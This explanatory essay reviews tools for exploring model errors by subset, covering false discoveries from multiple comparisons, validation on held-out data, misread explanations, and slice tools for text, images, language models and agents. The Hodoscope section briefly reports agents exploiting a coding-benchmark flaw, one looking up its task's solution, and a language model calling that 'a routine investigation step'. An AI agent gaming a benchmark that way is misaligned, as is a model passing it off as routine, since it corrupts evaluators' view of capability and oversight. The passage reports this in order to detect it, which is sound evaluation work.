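Testing many subsets produces false alarms, even when the subsets are large. A statistical test at the 5% level raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is nothing to find, so someone who tests 1,000 subsets of pure noise should expect about 50 false alarms. With only 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one is 64%.

People exploring charts rarely run formal tests, but *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (2016) argues that they run implicit ones. In one of its examples, a researcher links two charts of census data so that selecting people by salary filters the chart of gender. Each time she makes a selection, she is checking whether the gender chart changes. If it doesn't, she moves on, and nobody counts the comparison.

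In *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018) measured how often people draw false conclusions when exploring data visually. They used artificial data about shopping or sleep, so they knew which relationships were real. Over 60% of the insights users reported were false.

Zgraggen's doctoral thesis, *Towards Accessible Data Analysis* (2018), gives a fuller account. The 28 participants were students who had taken at least an introductory statistics course. They had up to 15 minutes with a tool that let them filter and link charts. They were asked for "any reliable observations" and reported 155. On average, 74% of a participant's claims to have found something were false, and these claims accounted for nearly all the mistakes. Claims that there was no difference were almost always right.

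That figure partly reflects how few real relationships the data contained. The shopping data had 12 attributes, which Zgraggen paired off so that each was related to only one other. So only 6 of the 66 possible pairs were related, and someone who picked pairs at random would have been wrong 91% of the time. Not every claim concerned a pair, but more of the participants' claims would probably have been true in data with more real relationships.

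The participants also had little reason to be careful. Sarma, Pu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Odds and Insights* that without rewards and penalties, people may have just tried to report as much as possible. The charts also didn't show how uncertain the averages were. Sarma and colleagues addressed both problems in an experiment where 180 online participants played a manager deciding which sales regions were profitable. Each region had 200 stores, but participants saw figures for only 20 of them. They judged 12, 16 or 20 regions at a time. When they called a region profitable, they gained 50 points if they were right and lost 150 if they were wrong. The researchers chose these values to encourage participants to keep false discoveries below 25% of the regions they called profitable.

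None of the displays brought the average false discovery rate that low. An ordinary statistical test that didn't correct for the number of regions would have had a rate of about 45%. People who saw a dot for each store had a higher rate than the test. Those who saw the mean with a confidence interval had a rate of 39%, and those who saw a full probability curve for the mean had a rate of 34%, but these more cautious groups also missed more of the profitable regions.

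The dots showed how much the stores varied, much as FINCH's band shows how much the predictions vary. The other two displays showed how uncertain the average was, and people used that information. FINCH would probably mislead fewer users if its band showed the standard error.

But better displays didn't lead people to allow for how many regions they had looked at. They were about as likely to wrongly call a given region profitable when shown 20 regions as when shown 12, and only two of the 180 people described allowing for the number of regions in advance. They also saw all the regions at once, whereas users of a subset tool see one or two curves at a time and would have to remember how many they had already dismissed.

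Asking users to express their beliefs visually may help them avoid false discoveries. *Visual Belief Elicitation Reduces the Incidence of False Discovery* (2023) reports that people make fewer of them when a tool does this.

### Correcting for the search

Statisticians have several ways to allow for the number of tests. They start from the p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if only chance were at work. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual p-value threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. For 1,000 subsets, a difference would need a p-value below 0.00005, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm to at most 5%.

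The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one, in position $k$, that satisfies

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m} \times 0.05$$

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no more than 0.05 times its rank divided by the number of tests. It then accepts that result and all those before it. With 1,000 subsets, for example, it accepts the results with the ten smallest p-values if the tenth is no more than 0.0005. On average, at most about 5% of the accepted results will be false. This suits a user who wants a list of leads and can tolerate a few false ones.

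Both methods require counting every test. Zgraggen illustrates this with an invented charity worker who looks through ten years of random data on whether donors gave again. One year stands out, with a p-value of 0.028, and the worker credits that year's thank-you gift. Correcting for all ten years raises the p-value to about 0.3.

To see how much the count matters, Zgraggen converted the students' observations into statistical tests and checked them in three ways.

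| How the observations were checked | False discoveries |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 74% |
| Same data, counting only reported observations | 11% |
| Same data, counting every comparison | 6% |
| New data | 5% |

Even the worst of these checks removed most of the false claims, so a flawed test is far better than none. But it let through twice the 5% it was supposed to allow, because it ignored comparisons that participants made but didn't report. Zgraggen found 620 of these unreported comparisons by reviewing recordings and eye-tracking data with each participant, which is impractical in everyday analysis.

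Software could count the comparisons a user makes. Zgraggen's thesis describes a prototype that automatically tests each filtered chart against the whole dataset, lists every result and shows how much of the user's allowance for false discoveries remains. It is hard to infer what the user was looking for, because the same chart can prompt a claim about an average, a spread or the shape of a distribution. A simple program that Zgraggen trained to sort participants' spoken descriptions into five kinds of claim was right 68% of the time.

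Users also choose each subset after seeing the last one. *VizRec* (2018), on software that recommends charts, points out that the standard corrections for multiple testing assume the tests were fixed in advance. It suggests counting every pattern the user could have examined, such as all subsets defined by up to three conditions. With 100 two-valued features, there are about 1.3 million of these, so the p-value would have to be below 0.00000004, which requires a difference of about five and a half standard errors instead of two. A difference that just passes an ordinary test would need about eight times as many rows to pass this one. This test may therefore miss a serious problem affecting a small group, though it will still detect large effects in large subsets.

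### Checking on new data

A simpler remedy is to explore one set of rows and test the findings on another. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 subsets really are unusual. A user who tests all 1,000 at the 5% level might flag 60, 50 of them falsely. Testing those 60 again on new data at the same level would leave only two or three of the false ones, while most of the real ones should survive if the subsets are large enough. The user doesn't have to remember how many charts they looked at, because none of those charts included the new rows.

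Some claims are easier to check on new data than others. To check the shape of a curve of predictions, the user needs only more rows to feed to the model. To check an error rate, they also need the true outcomes, and the model mustn't have been trained on those rows. If no more data is available, users can set aside some of what they have before they start exploring. Setting aside half raises the standard errors in each part by about 41%, which matters most in small subsets.

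The reserved rows also become less useful as a check with repeated use. Suppose a difference between employees over and under 35 disappears in the reserved rows, and the user tries cut-offs of 40 and then 45 on those same rows. The user is now exploring the reserved rows too, and may find a cut-off that shows a difference only there.

Divisi has a version of this split built in. It searches for subgroups in a discovery set and shows the user figures calculated on an evaluation set. Other subgroup-finding tools use statistical corrections, but Sivaraman and colleagues thought p-value thresholds were less suitable for exploration that involves several measures at once.

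The split works well for a rule chosen entirely from the discovery set. If the rule looked bad only by chance, its error rate in the evaluation set should be close to normal. But when users reorder the list, Divisi uses the evaluation set to rank the rules. Suppose half of the 48,842 people in the census data are in the evaluation set, and the list contains 1,000 separate rules that each cover 1% of them, or about 244 people. If the model's true error rate is 11.6% for every group, each measured rate has a standard error of about two percentage points, and the highest of the 1,000 will be around 18%. A user who sorts by error rate will see that group first. Real lists contain overlapping rules, which makes the effect somewhat smaller, but anyone planning to act on the top result should keep a third set of rows that Divisi doesn't use.

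Users can still misinterpret a pattern that holds on new data. For example, if correlated features produced a curve's slope, they will produce it again in the next sample.

### Concluding more than the display shows

Many tools show users a group of instances on which a model does badly and leave them to work out what the instances have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people get this right, using a model that identifies objects in everyday photographs. They used two programs, Domino and PlaneSpot, to find groups of similar images that the model often got wrong, and made other groups by picking its errors at random. The 60 groups covered airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli.

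Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 groups, without knowing where the groups came from. For each group, they looked at 20 images, with the model's errors outlined in red, and described where they thought the model did badly. They also marked the images that fitted their description. The study produced 180 descriptions, three for each group.

Johnson and colleagues then collected up to 40 images that matched each description and ran the model on them. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy was more than 20 percentage points lower on those images than on images of the same object in general. They found enough matching images (at least 15) for 136 of the descriptions.

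| Source of the group | Correct descriptions | Average images that fitted, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| All | 51% | – |

Domino clearly helped, while PlaneSpot's advantage over random errors could have been due to chance. The two programs' groups were equally easy to summarise, so this doesn't explain why Domino's descriptions were more accurate. For both programs together, the number of images that fitted a description barely predicted whether it was correct. Of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% overall.

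Programs that group similar-looking failures can suggest patterns that aren't real. Suppose a model finds 70% of stop signs in any weather, so it misses the signs in 60 of 200 snowy photographs. A program could fill a group with 20 of those 60, and a user who saw it would probably conclude that the model fails in snow. That description would fit every image in the group but still be false, because the model does no worse in snow than in other weather. The user wouldn't see this because the group leaves out the 140 snowy photographs that the model got right.

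Tools for tabular data can create the same problem. A cluster, or a group of dots that a SUBPLEX user circles, may leave out most of the instances that fit the user's summary of it. Users can fix this by turning the summary into a filter and recalculating the error rate for everything that passes. A rule in Divisi already covers everyone who satisfies it, including people the model got right, so its error rate is fair for that description.

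The students also interpreted the same groups differently. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the groups that came from the two programs, and all three disagreed for 30%. They agreed, for example, about a group of images showing broccoli on pizza. The study was small, with fifteen students and one model, and the students weren't specialists in the subject of the images. Even so, a team that relies on one person's description of a group is probably missing other plausible ones. Johnson and colleagues suggest discussing several possible descriptions of each group.

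They also suggest that tools should search for counter-evidence, meaning images that fit the user's description but that the model got right. Most existing tools instead retrieve more examples like those that prompted the idea. Some participants had wanted to search for other images to check how good their description was. Nobody in this study tried such a feature, but it would address the snow problem directly because it would retrieve the 140 successes first.

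People can also read too much into an explanation that covers every relevant instance. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, asked 200 people online to judge statements about four types of explanation. Some statements were about information the explanation gave, and others were about information it left out. For instance, a counterfactual might show that an applicant would get a loan if their income were slightly higher. This doesn't show that income is the model's most important feature, but a reader could easily think so.

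The two types of explanation that people understood best, feature importance and a plot of how the model's decisions change across feature values, were also the ones they over-interpreted most. Counterfactuals and descriptions of the model's structure were harder to understand but less misleading. People who misread an explanation were more confident than those who recognised its limits, so a user's confidence is not a sign that they read it correctly. The mistakes came from the readers, since all the explanations were accurate and described simple models.

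Xuan and colleagues didn't test subset curves, but these are also easy to read and omit a lot. A curve that rises with temperature for winter days off doesn't show what happens on winter workdays, and an average curve can rise even if the prediction falls for some individual days. Kleinau and colleagues went beyond these limits in their own conclusion about exercise and blood pressure. Xuan and colleagues recommend stating an explanation's limits openly and adding other explanations to fill the gaps. A subset tool could do this with a line of text listing the groups that the current comparison leaves out and a button to add them.

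### When exploration is enough

Defenders of these tools can reply that exploration is supposed to produce hypotheses to test later. Sivaraman and colleagues explicitly treat subgroup analysis as exploration instead of hypothesis testing. On this view, false leads are normal, and a tool that suppressed every doubtful pattern would also suppress some important ones.

The reply is good if somebody actually does the testing. The What-If Tool user who saw an unexpectedly flat curve, for example, could settle the matter by checking whether the feature was reaching the model. If checking a lead takes an hour and a missed fault would take up 20 hours later, checking saves time overall even when nine leads in ten are false. Sarma and colleagues make a similar point about monitoring, where investigating a few false alarms may do much less harm than missing an important event.

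People often skip the second step. *To design interfaces for exploratory data analysis, we need theories* (2021) discusses research suggesting that users of exploratory tools often do rough confirmatory analysis, treating what they see as evidence for or against a claim. Only about a quarter of Zgraggen's participants mentioned wanting to verify an observation with a statistical test, although the instructions had asked for reliable observations. The Divisi participants were choosing findings to present to an airline, and an airline might well change its service based on them without running another study.

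The reply therefore fails when the next step is a decision, such as withdrawing a model, changing a treatment, or telling a regulator that a group faces discrimination. It also fails when nobody can collect more data, as with a finished clinical trial, unless the researchers set some patients' records aside before they began. And it doesn't help an auditor who explores a model, finds no problem and reports that there is none. Noise and small samples can hide a real difference as easily as create a false one, and an auditor who has found nothing has no hypothesis to test.

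## Do these tools work for text, images and language models?

Subset tools can work on text and images, but someone has to create usable features first. A row of bike data already has an hour and a temperature, while a photograph is a grid of pixels and a prompt (the text a user sends to a language model) is a string of words. Sivaraman and colleagues point out that a single word or pixel may have no meaning on its own, which makes it hard to see what a group of texts or images has in common. Filtering photographs by the brightness of one pixel would not be useful, and a filter for the word "bank" would mix texts about loans with texts about rivers.

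The features people create are mostly yes-or-no descriptions, such as "mentions the police" or "taken at night". A dependence curve for such a feature would have only two points, so the tools usually compare two rates instead, such as the error rate with and without the feature. Overwriting the feature, as a PDP does, is also difficult, because removing a mention of the police from a prompt means rewriting the sentence, which changes other things too. The tools therefore compare different real texts, and correlated features can mislead users as they can in FINCH.

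### Unsafe answers to 38,000 prompts

Sivaraman and colleagues tried Divisi on PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of about 145,000 answers that language models gave to about 38,000 prompts. Each row has a prompt, two answers, and labels for whether each answer seemed safe. They first asked which prompts tended to get two unsafe answers.

Divisi was used to search 75,000 prompts, with features that each record whether a prompt contains any word from a cluster of similar words. One cluster includes "phishing", "ddos" and "botnet", and another includes "any", "some" and "few". There are about 21 billion ways to choose three of the top 5,000 clusters, which were kept as features, but with a sample of 200 rows, Divisi finished the search in about six seconds.

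Many of the subsets it ranked highest were about specific crimes, such as money laundering and cyberattacks. The fifth-ranked subset combined the clusters "enforcement, personnel" and "law, laws", and included prompts about evading the authorities. Sivaraman and colleagues switched off one condition at a time to see how much each contributed.

| Prompts with words from | Both answers unsafe |
|---|---|
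| Both clusters | 84% |
| "Enforcement, personnel" | 80% |
| "Law, laws" | 52% |

The rate is nearly as high for the enforcement words alone as for the two clusters together. Divisi's score for whether every condition contributes is 84 divided by 80, or 1.05, barely above 1. A user could drop the law words and have a simpler rule that works almost as well.

Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that answers about breaking the law may seem less unsafe when the prompt doesn't mention law enforcement directly. The 52% isn't the rate for those prompts, though, because it includes prompts that contain both kinds of word. Suppose a quarter of the prompts with law words also have enforcement words. The rate $r$ for the other three quarters then satisfies

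$$0.25 \times 84 + 0.75\,r = 52,$$

which gives about 41%. The true contrast would be larger than the table suggests.

You can't tell from the three rates whether the two clusters interact, because you also need the rate for prompts with neither. Suppose half the prompts with enforcement words also have law words, so that the rate for prompts with enforcement words but no law words is 76%. Among prompts with law words, the rate is then 43 points higher when enforcement words are also present (84% compared with 41%). If the rate for prompts with neither is 33%, the difference without law words is also 43 points and there is no interaction. If it is 60%, the difference is only 16 points and the interaction is strong.

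The comparison doesn't show that the words caused the unsafe answers either. Prompts that mention the police may contain different requests from prompts that don't. The labels record perceived safety, so a mention of the police could have affected the labelling as well as the answers. Language models wrote the prompts to fit preset categories of harm, so some of the patterns may reflect how those models phrase requests about crime.

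The data also has about two rows per prompt. If Divisi splits it by row, the same prompt can appear in both the discovery set and the evaluation set, which makes the evaluation set a weaker check than it looks.

In a second search, Sivaraman and colleagues looked for prompts that got one safe answer and one unsafe one. This happened for 15.9% of prompts overall and 29% of those asking for addresses. Divisi's map showed that many of the address prompts also contained "try" or "trying", and the rate for prompts with both features was over 38%. This lead needs testing on new prompts, because the group is small and they found it by looking through overlaps.

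The 13 data scientists in the Divisi study worked with airline data, so nobody outside the team tried this analysis. Two participants wondered whether the approach could work for images or molecules. Sivaraman and colleagues caution that the choice and clustering of words can greatly affect whether the resulting rules are meaningful.

### Comparing two language models word by word

Word clusters ignore context, so "were" counts the same in "if you were" and "they were". *BEHAVIORBOX* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) describes each word together with its context to find where one language model predicts text better than another.

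Tjuatja and Neubig's method represents each word in its context with 768 numbers from a separate language model, plus the probabilities that the two models being compared gave to that word. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to reconstruct these 770 numbers from a few of 3,000 features. Each feature's subset contains the words that activate it most strongly, up to 50. They kept a subset if the two models' probabilities for its words typically differed by more than 0.1, or by a factor of more than about 2.7.

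They compared Llama-7B, a model from 2023, with a version trained for chat. On about 80 million words of web pages, books, code and other text, the chat version had a perplexity of 13.9, compared with 9.9 for the original. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so the chat version was clearly worse on average. Yet it did better on 17 of the 26 subsets, many of them involving narrative style, web content or common phrases, a pattern that the average alone would not show. Each subset has at most 50 words, so this doesn't mean that the chat version was better on most of the text.

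Tjuatja and Neubig also tested whether such differences appear when models write freely. They used their subsets to predict which of two larger models would use each of eight strings, such as tabs and commas, more often. They then counted the strings in 500 texts from each model. Six of the eight differences were statistically significant in the predicted direction, when chance alone would produce fewer than one. A seventh string, "morrow", didn't appear in these texts, but in a sample of 5,000 it appeared 20 times in the predicted model's writing and never in the other's.

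That evidence about the models is better than most methods of this kind have, but it doesn't show whether the subsets would help the people who might use them. Tjuatja and Neubig judged the subsets' usefulness mostly by inspecting them, and didn't run a user study.

### Describing images in sentences and concepts

For images, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, use whole sentences as features. Their method looks for situations in which a program that locates objects in photographs tends to fail. A language model proposes descriptions, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person", using its general knowledge and captions of sample images. A second model, which can read both images and text, then scores how well each object fits each description:

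$$c = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

Here $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$ measure how strongly the second model favours answering "yes" or "no" when asked whether the object fits the description. The method keeps a description if, among objects with $c$ above 0.5, errors become more common as $c$ rises. This is again a kind of dependence curve, with fit to the description on the horizontal axis and error rate on the vertical. The method rejected "very distant cars", for example, because errors didn't rise consistently.

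Zhang and colleagues tested this method on 21 kinds of detection failure that three researchers had defined and annotators had marked by hand. For each kind, they checked the ten objects that the method ranked as the best fit. On average, 73% belonged to that kind, compared with 63% for the best earlier method. Real data would be harder because it also contains miscellaneous errors. Zhang and colleagues removed these from the test by replacing the detectors' predictions with correct answers wherever no defined failure applied.

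They also retrained a detector with extra weight on images of partly hidden bicycles. Its accuracy score for bicycles rose to 33.6, compared with 28.6 after ordinary retraining. But the weighted version also used a learning rate five times as high, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from targeting those images.

Zhang and colleagues built an interactive version in which the user discusses possible failures with a chatbot, selects some and submits them for checking. They present it through screenshots, and all their measurements come from the automated version, so there is no evidence yet on whether the conversation helps people find failures.

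A description from an outside model may reflect little of how the model under study works. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using models that first predict human-readable concepts, such as a bird's size, and then use only those concepts to predict the class. It groups a model's errors by the concepts the model predicted. To explain a group, it changes one concept at a time and finds which changes would move the most images out of the group.

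One group contained land birds that the model had mistaken for water birds. The explanation for this group was the concept "medium size", which the model had predicted wrongly. About 94% of medium-sized birds in the data were water birds, so this mistake pushed the model towards the wrong class. Many of these birds also had water in the background, but that doesn't explain the errors by itself, because the model was right about 80% or so of land birds photographed against water. Konforti and colleagues had to look outside the group for that figure, because their method builds groups only from errors.

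The method was tested on four image datasets with known failures. Of the ten images that best represented the group closest to each failure, between 78% and 100% showed that failure. The method did better than the alternatives in nearly every comparison. These scores are hard to compare with other papers' results. For example, Domino, an older method, scores 100% on a bird dataset in Zhang and colleagues' paper, but between 53% and 72% on a version of the same dataset in Konforti and colleagues'. The two papers used different models and selected images differently, which evidently affects the scores a lot.

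The main drawback is that somebody has to supply the concepts. The bird data has 112 annotations for parts of the bird, plus the background, and a failure caused by something outside that list would be hard to explain. Konforti and colleagues tested the method against known failures but not on users. In principle, though, the concepts turn each image into a row of a table that a user could filter.

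### Slicing evaluations of language models and agents

Several tools from 2026 apply the same idea to test results for language models. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents one for LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The site ranks models by their overall results, but about 30% of the prompts in its data concern software and AI development, so the ranking suits some users better than others.

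Jung and colleagues' tool lets users select the kinds of prompt they care about, weight each kind, and see how the ranking of models changes. Suppose model A wins 70% of its coding comparisons and 45% of its writing comparisons, while model B wins 50% and 55%. A ranks higher if coding has more than a third of the weight, and B ranks higher if it has less. Both rankings are correct for their weights, so a user who mostly writes letters should choose B.

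Small slices contain few votes, so win rates within them are imprecise. Jung and colleagues sorted 135,634 comparisons among 53 models into 400 clusters of prompts. If every model appeared equally often, each would have about 13 comparisons in an average cluster, and its win rate there would have a standard error of about 14 percentage points. They also merged the clusters into 53 broader categories. In an average category, each model would have about 97 comparisons and a standard error of about five points, which is enough to show large differences but not to rank similar models.

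Looking inside the slices can also reveal uninformative votes. More than 1,000 prompts were simple greetings, and people picked a winner in 79% of those comparisons even though the answers often barely differed.

Other tools examine agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in many steps, for example by running commands. *Hodoscope*, by Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), maps agents' actions. A language model summarises each action in general terms, so that similar actions in different projects appear close together. The map highlights areas where one group of agents is more active than the others. Users can click on points there to see what the agents did.

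Zhong and colleagues used this map to find a flaw in a coding benchmark that had inflated the scores of at least five models. One model's score fell from 50% to 18.8% after the benchmark's maintainers fixed it. On three benchmarks, reviewing actions in an order based on the same calculation led to a confirmed problem within about four actions on average, 6 to 23 times faster than choosing actions at random. Those figures come from fixed rules that recognised the problem automatically. Only Zhong and colleagues reviewed the cases, so other people might take longer to realise that an action is suspicious. The map also needs a group to compare with, and it won't highlight misbehaviour that is equally common in every group.

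In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a language model flags behaviours in agents' transcripts, such as correcting a mistake, and the analysis compares how often agents succeed with and without each flag. The difference is hard to interpret because agents may make, and therefore correct, more mistakes on difficult tasks. This would make correcting mistakes look harmful even if it helps.

Similar tools are appearing quickly. *CLEAR* (2026) describes a dashboard where users can filter a model's answers by the problems a language model found in them, and *Agentic CLEAR Automating Multi-Level Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Yehudai, Eden and Shmueli-Scheuer, 2026) extends it to agents. *InconLens* (2026) lines up successful and failed runs of the same agents so users can see where the runs diverged. *Transect* (2026) describes a timeline of an agent's activities linked to the original transcript,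 and warns that organising the evidence this way doesn't make up for too few observations.

There has been much less research on whether these tools help people. Jung and colleagues watched ten practitioners use their tool and concluded that it helped the practitioners read rankings more critically, but the study was qualitative and didn't measure whether they chose better models. In *Lexara* (2026), Palani and Setlur had six developers keep diaries for two weeks while using a toolkit for testing models that answer questions with charts. One developer found the detailed scores "almost too much at first", and another rejected the toolkit's recommended model because their own count favoured a different one. The closest thing to a controlled test is Hossain and colleagues' experiment comparing ExCritique with a spreadsheet-style display.

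### When a model writes the label

Like VINE, many newer methods form a subset first and then label it. A language model often writes the label, which can be wrong.

Automatic labels are wrong often enough to matter. Tjuatja and Neubig had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write their labels and check them in a second round, but still had to rewrite some by hand and discard subsets that no label fitted. Jung and colleagues moved 13% of their clusters to different categories after a language model had sorted them. In a more worrying example, Konforti and colleagues show the keywords that two older methods produced to explain a model's errors on a group of women. One method's keywords included "native" and the other's included "man", so anyone who relied on them to fix the model would have started with the wrong problem.

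A label can also make something serious sound harmless. Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an action in which an agent looked up the solution to its task, and Claude called it "a routine investigation step". Claude recognised the problem only after they gave it a report of the flaw. SUBPLEX's users asked what its unlabelled map meant, but they might not have asked if the map had come with fluent labels.

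Having people write the labels doesn't remove the problem, since only about half the descriptions in Johnson and colleagues' study were correct. Whoever writes the description, users should check it against all the data, as with the snowy stop signs. Zhang and colleagues' method does something similar by scoring every object against a sentence.

If a language model does the checking, its mistakes can swamp a rare subset. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 conversations really fit a label, and the checker finds them all but also wrongly accepts 2% of the rest. It then accepts 2,980 conversations, of which 1,980 don't fit. If the model under study fails in 40% of the conversations that fit and 10% of the others, the measured failure rate is

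$$\frac{0.4 \times 1000 + 0.1 \times 1980}{2980} \approx 20\%.$$

Half of the true rate is missing, although the checker was right about 98% of the conversations. Reading 50 of the accepted conversations would reveal the problem, because about 33 of them wouldn't fit the label.
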